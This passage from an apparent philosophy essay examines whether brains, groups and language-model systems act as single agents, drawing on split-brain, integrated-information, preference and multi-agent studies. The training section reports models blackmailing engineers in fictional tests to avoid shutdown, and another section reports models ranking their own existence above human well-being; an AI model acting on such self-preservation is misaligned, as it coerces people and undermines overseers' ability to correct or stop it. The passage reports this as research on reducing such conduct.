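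The links between regions were also uncertain. The researchers did not find the original indirect link among the 15 self-controllers. When they examined all 59 participants who had shown any self-control, they found that link, the direct link the 2009 team had expected, and an unexpected link in the opposite direction.

Fifteen people are too few to show that the dorsolateral region plays no part. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, tested 41 young women and linked its activity to restraint. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (2021) suggests that the region may take over when the valuation region keeps responding to taste despite a person's goals. The dorsolateral region's contribution may therefore depend on the situation.

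Scholz and colleagues think their results fit a simpler account, in which people give each quality of a food a weight and add up the results. Suppose a cake scores +2 for taste and −2 for health. Someone who gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0.5 gets a total of 2 − 1 = +1 and eats it. Someone who gives taste the same weight but health a weight of 1.5 gets 2 − 3 = −1 and declines.

This is very close to the reply Simmias could have given about thirst. Nothing in the brain has to command anything else, because the choice depends on the total. One could say the whole governs its parts, but only in the sense that a sum "governs" the numbers in it. The account doesn't explain why one dieter gives health three times as much weight as another, and a controlling region might still be part of the explanation.

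Neither study could have detected a power belonging to the whole brain, since both compared regions with each other. Scans also show only which activity accompanies a choice. Changing a region's activity is a better test of what it causes. Scholz and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation over the right dorsolateral region lowered the value people put on foods, but that experiment also shows a part of the brain, rather than the whole, affecting a decision.

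### Two hemispheres and one patient

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibers, connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to treat severe epilepsy. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes what Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began to discover in these patients in the 1960s. If a blindfolded patient holds a comb in the left hand, the right hemisphere feels it, but the patient can't name it because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When asked to use the object, however, the patient combs their hair with the left hand.

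The classical conclusion was that after split-brain surgery each hemisphere perceives, and to some extent acts, by itself. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the claim about action. Its two patients could not compare shapes shown on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception was divided. But they could report an object anywhere in the visual field, and identify it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The researchers concluded that the surgery splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

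Volz, Hillyard and colleagues replied in *Unifying control over the body* (2018) that the hemispheres might be exchanging information in other ways. Either hemisphere can control simple pointing with either hand, and some crude information about location may pass through deeper parts of the brain. The hemispheres can also give each other cues, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face. One earlier patient could name numbers shown only to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

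Another patient saw "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun. The drawing showed both words even though neither hemisphere had combined them, so we should be wary of inferring a single mind from a single coordinated performance.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides, judged the evidence insufficient to decide whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two, and suggested that the answer might lie somewhere in between. The disagreement has continued. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue that automatic processes are split in these patients while conscious ones remain unified.

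Which side is right matters less for the question of ruling, because on either view the experiments do not reveal a whole that directs the two hemispheres. If each hemisphere is a separate agent, two parts share control of one body. If there is a single agent, its unity seems to depend on whatever signals still pass between the hemispheres.

### One centimeter of fibers

In 2025 a team that included Gazzaniga reported on a patient known as B.T., whose surgeon had meant to cut the entire corpus callosum but stopped early because of trouble with an artery. About a centimeter at the back remained. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In these tasks, information had to pass from one hemisphere to the other:

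| Task (correct answers out of trials) | B.T. | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the place with the other | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The researchers had expected B.T. to pass only the visual tests, because the fibers he had left normally connect visual areas, but he passed the other tests too. T.J., by contrast, said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand. Her sense of touch was fine, since she located all 26 touches when she could answer with the same hand.

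Some of these numbers are too small to mean much. N.R. named three objects out of five, which counts as a failure only because guessing would do that well about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. One more correct answer, as B.T. had, would have counted as a success. The touch test is much stronger evidence, especially T.J.'s 4 out of 30.

Brain scans support the behavioral results. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some callosal fibers, even when only a centimeter was left. Complete cuts disrupted this coordination throughout the brain. The deeper connections were intact in all four patients whom Bekir and colleagues tested, so those connections alone don't seem to be enough.

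B.T. was first tested almost six years after surgery, and the researchers suspect that by then his brain had rerouted signals through the remaining fibers. Some earlier patients with similar operations, tested within months, had trouble with certain tasks. Without early tests of B.T., nobody can say whether he lost abilities and regained them or never lost any.

His case is relevant to Clarke's question about how separate particles could make up one conscious being. T.J.'s hemispheres are as close together as B.T.'s and equally alive. The difference is whether the hemispheres can exchange signals, as a defender of Collins would have expected. The fibers only carry signals in both directions and do not control anything. So a person can act as one without any part of the brain being in overall command, as long as the parts can exchange signals.

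The implications of integrated information theory for B.T. are less clear. The theory's supporters stress the back of the brain, where his remaining fibers are. But Φ depends on the weakest division, which in his brain is probably the one between the hemispheres. Suppose each hemisphere had a Φ of 20 bits by itself, while the remaining fibers allowed only 5 bits between them. The whole brain's Φ could then be no more than about 5. By the exclusion postulate, B.T. would have two separate consciousnesses, although he passed every test as one person. Nobody has measured these quantities in a human brain, so the theory may still imply that he has only one. If it does not, its supporters would have to say that two minds can share a body so smoothly that neither the patient nor his doctors would notice.

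## Whether an artificial system can act as one agent

Artificial systems can have many more separable parts than a brain. A company may run copies of one *language model*, a program trained to continue text, on thousands of machines and set many copies to work on a single job. The dispute about the lyre raises two questions about such a system. Do its parts make up one agent? If so, do the agent's aims direct the parts, or only summarize what the parts would do anyway, as the average level of two connected tanks summarizes the level in each? A system could be an agent in this sense without feeling anything.

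### Agents that need not be conscious

Companies and courts pursue goals, although hardly anyone thinks a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with such groups and argues that both might, under certain conditions, bear responsibility for what they do. He regards conscious AI as a very hypothetical possibility. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016), he used integrated information theory to argue tentatively that groups have no consciousness of their own.

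A group can decide against most of its members. List and Philip Pettit discussed such cases in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Suppose three AI reviewers must decide whether to release a program, and the rule is to release it only if it is both reliable and secure:

| Reviewer | Reliable? | Secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

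If the group follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on reliability and security and then applying the rule to the results, but it then releases a program that two of its three members would have held back.

The group opposes most of its parts without needing any power of its own, since their votes and the rule fully determine what it does. A skeptic may say that there are only three reviewers, each following a rule. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account, based on psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronize their intentions. We cannot tell from a single vote which description is better. It would help to know whether the group keeps to its earlier judgments in new cases and corrects members who ignore them.

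List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies a similar approach to freedom. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. He does not require the system to be unpredictable or to run on indeterministic algorithms. In an earlier version of the paper (List 2024), he set a stricter test, asking whether viewing the system this way was indispensable.

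Both versions exclude the governor of a steam engine, because saying that it wants a certain speed adds nothing to the explanation of its behavior. A program that finds a flight canceled and books a train instead is a better candidate. According to Neuroscience News, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two generative AI agents and concluded that they met List's conditions, which draw on the work of Daniel Dennett.

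But a good explanation of what a system does may only summarize its behavior. Dennett himself discussed a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early, although its code had no explicit rule to do so. This description was useful to anyone playing against the program, but it didn't show an engineer what to change in its code to prevent the early queen moves.

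*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls List's conditions necessary but insufficient. It proposes that a stronger kind of freedom requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions. The ability to revise goals separates a self-governing system from an engine whose speed an engineer chose. The requirement of consciousness and emotions is harder to justify, because a system could compare its goals and drop one that conflicted with the rest, and it isn't obvious why it would have to feel anything to do so.

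### One model and many conversations

Before asking whether a language model is one agent, we have to decide what to count as the agent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. One reason not to identify it with the hardware, discussed in the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, is that the models run on distributed cloud hardware, so a user is not dealing with one fixed machine.

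This is similar to how a lyre and a reed instrument can share a tuning. Different machines may produce successive replies, but the conversation continues because each machine receives the record so far. It also means that one model can support many quasi-agents with opposed aims. If two parties to a lawsuit consult the same model in separate conversations, one quasi-agent will look for reasons to pay and the other for reasons not to.

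Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds these concepts useful but objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience. The mechanics are the right place to start for the question of agency. They show that a conversation's unity depends on a shared record, much as B.T.'s unity seems to depend on a centimeter of fibers, but they don't settle whether the two conversations in the lawsuit share any aims that come from the model itself, such as being honest with both clients.

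### A computer made of "dust"

Supporters of integrated information theory think that an ordinary computer is not one subject, whatever program it runs. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a basic stored-program computer with simple systems that it simulated perfectly. By the theory's measures, the computer and the system it simulated could behave identically without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. They conclude that a computer might simulate all our behavior, perhaps even our neurons, without being conscious as we are.

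*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes four logic gates that form a single integrated whole, and a computer made of 117 gates that reproduces their behavior. But the computer as a whole has no integrated information, because one can divide it without losing any causal power. The paper calls such a machine an aggregate of "dust". Only small pieces of it, such as its clock and memory registers, are integrated, and their structure is the same whatever the computer simulates.

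In this theory, only the most integrated whole truly exists, and only what exists can cause anything. When someone decides to raise a hand, the decision therefore causes the movement, rather than the neurons. The theory also holds that a computer does not exist as a single whole, so it cannot cause anything as a whole.

The ruler in this account is still part of the body. The theory places consciousness in a "main complex", probably toward the back of the cortex. If someone resolves not to drink alcohol but drinks because of an overwhelming urge, the theory treats the urge as external, even if it arises elsewhere in the same brain. The Stoics said something similar about the commanding part of the soul and a dry throat.

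If the theory is right, a computer is not a conscious subject. This rules out its being an agent only if agents have to be conscious. If the four gates controlled a valve, the 117-gate computer in their place would open and close it at exactly the same moments, and a neighbor whose home was flooded would have the same reason to change the program. The theory's supporters allow that a rolling rock can crash into a car in what they call an extrinsic sense, and a computer could govern a valve in that sense.

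Kanai and Ma (2026) reply on the question of consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that what matters for consciousness must belong to the system and not to an observer's description. But they argue that treating the hardware elements as the units is also an outsider's choice, since a unit might be a combination of elements. They also do not assume that consciousness can exist at only one scale. If consciousness depends on causal organization, a simulation that physically has the right organization would be conscious, even if it looks like a collection of separate parts when examined transistor by transistor.

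They illustrate "the right organization" with two variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and an input u:

next x = y, next y = x ⊕ u

Here ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same, and x is the output. If u stays at 0, the variables simply swap values. Three devices could produce the same outputs:

- a pair of memory registers that the machine rewrites at every step;
- a longer circuit with a fresh pair of components for every step;
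- a table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs.

If both variables start at 0 and u stays at 0, the output is always 0. Holding y at 1 in the first device means fixing one register, and the output is then 1 from the next step on. In the long circuit, it means fixing a different component at every step. In the table, nothing corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the first device has the original's internal organization.

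Their reply is conditional, as they acknowledge. They do not show that consciousness depends on such organization, and they have no rule for choosing the correct scale. If several scales count, one machine might contain several subjects rather than a single unified one. Integrated information theory gives a definite answer here, but only by assuming its exclusion postulate.

The example also applies to aims. If a lasting aim directs a system, changing that aim should change what the system does in many different situations, as fixing one register changes every later output. If the "aim" only summarizes separate habits, like entries in a table, someone would have to change the habits one at a time.

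### Consistent choices and what they are good for

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models, again and again, which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel any bias toward the first. From the answers they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, so that

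P(x chosen over y) = F((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of ½. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If real choices fit such a pattern, a single ranking describes them well.

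Larger models fitted better, were more decisive, and seldom went in circles by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form such cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. Some rankings were disturbing, with models placing their own existence above human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense.

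Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a ranking fitted to a model's choices is anything more than a summary of them. They estimated the preferences of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one named an outcome the model ranked high and the other named one it ranked low. Three other models judged the work without seeing the promises.

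| Version tested | Compared with | How often judges preferred the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to work hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any task. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could tell the difference.

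This is good evidence that the measured rankings did not direct the writing, but it isn't evidence that the models had no aims. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, because she aims to translate well. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so what the models wrote depended partly on its consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused.

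Another criticism is that a model's preferences change with the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Their broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a related test with countries, the task affected the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most and the smallest model the least.

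A model can be consistent within each task and still change from one task to the next, so this need not conflict with the finding that larger models are more coherent. People do this too. A speechwriter may argue for opposite policies on Monday and Tuesday, but we can usually find out what the speechwriter wants when nobody is paying for a speech. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the neutral condition does not provide a similar baseline for a model, because it behaves like one more context and not like an average of the others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives more support to the idea of a stable center, finding that answers swing when researchers repeat a question but cluster around a concentrated core.

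### What carries over from training

Training experiments test aims more directly, because researchers change the model and then look for effects elsewhere. Anthropic, where Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues work, had found that some models, from many developers, blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Their study, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), began with this problem.

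Training on similar temptations brought blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of staged temptations, and the model did better on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut misconduct to less than a third, though neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test.

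Learning to advise other people changed what the model did when it was in trouble itself. We would expect this if both kinds of behavior had a common source, but not if they were separate habits. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that two models given identical final training came to express different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how a model should behave. What a model learns from an example apparently depends on something more general that it has already learned.

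The common source could be a skill at recognizing ethical dilemmas rather than an aim. Such a skill would help with both advice and the test. The effects also do not always spread, since the training on staged temptations improved behavior mainly in similar situations.

The contrast that Kutasov and colleagues found suggests that a model can be more unified in some respects than in others, and that the kind of training affects how unified it is. A model whose honesty carries over between law, medicine and chess has an aim that directs it in all three, whereas a model that needs separate training in each subject has three habits grouped under the word "honesty".

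### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test of whether a group of models is more than its individual members. Ten copies of a model each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies cannot communicate and are not told how many of them there are. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

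The task is hard for agents that think alike. Suppose ten agents have a target of 52. If they all say 5, the total is 50, and if they all then say 6, it is 60. The group can alternate between these totals forever. It can succeed if eight agents say 5 and two say 6. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received invented personalities. In the third, they received the rules, personalities, and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

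One of his measures builds on the theory in *Reconciling emergences*. If V is the group's error and Xₖ is the guess of agent k, adjusted for the target, the score is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions add up to. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which he had broken the links between agents or between rounds.

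Pooling the groups gave evidence that scores were above zero in all three conditions. Individually, only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The pooled evidence was strongest for groups given only the rules and weakest for groups told to think about the other agents. But only the groups told to think about the others settled into a stable, coordinated pattern, in which the guesses of any three agents helped to predict the group's next error. Even in those groups, three agents' guesses predicted the error only slightly better than the guesses of the best two among them.

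Such a score therefore measures something other than unity of purpose. Ten soldiers who always step left or right together, alternating at every beat, would be acting as one in the everyday sense. But the squad's position gives 1 bit about its next position, and so does each soldier's, so they get a very low score of S = 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl notes that the measure penalizes this kind of overlap, which is why he used several tests.

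Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although the groups coordinated in different ways. Groups did better when they had both overlap between the agents and *synergy*, which is information that the agents carry only jointly, but neither predicted success alone. Riedl interprets this to mean that the groups, like human teams, need shared goals and complementary roles. He also warns that synergy is not a sign of sophisticated thought. Riedl set the target and his program supplied the corrections, so the group did not choose its own goal.

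Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system emergent only if it has synergy of this kind. They describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that found such synergy inside single models. In the middle layers of several language models, pairs of components carried much information jointly. Disabling these components damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling others, and untrained networks lacked this pattern. This is evidence that a trained model is integrated, but not that it has one set of aims.

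In their example, people who used an AI improved even on questions that neither they nor the AI could answer alone. Together, a person and the AI had an ability that neither had separately, but when the session ended, no joint aim remained to direct either of them.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Suppose a company sets 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem, and within days they have a proof. It would be natural to describe this as something the group did. But a crowd can succeed without being one agent. If the agents worked separately and each had a chance of one in 5,000 of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is

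1 − (1 − 1/5000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Real agents that share partial results will do better than this, and a project of that size presumably needs a lot of organization. But that organization can come from a program that hands out tasks, or from people who choose the problem and a checker that rejects faulty steps. The agents would then be like parts of an engine whose governor and desired speed are both supplied from outside.

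Researchers could get better evidence by disturbing the group. They could give a few hundred agents a conflicting instruction and see whether the others noticed and corrected them, or announce halfway through that the original question was badly posed and see whether the agents revised their plans together. They could also watch what the group did after finishing the proof. A group with a lasting aim of its own would have some reason to choose a particular new problem, while a group that had only been carrying out an assignment would stop or wait for the next one.
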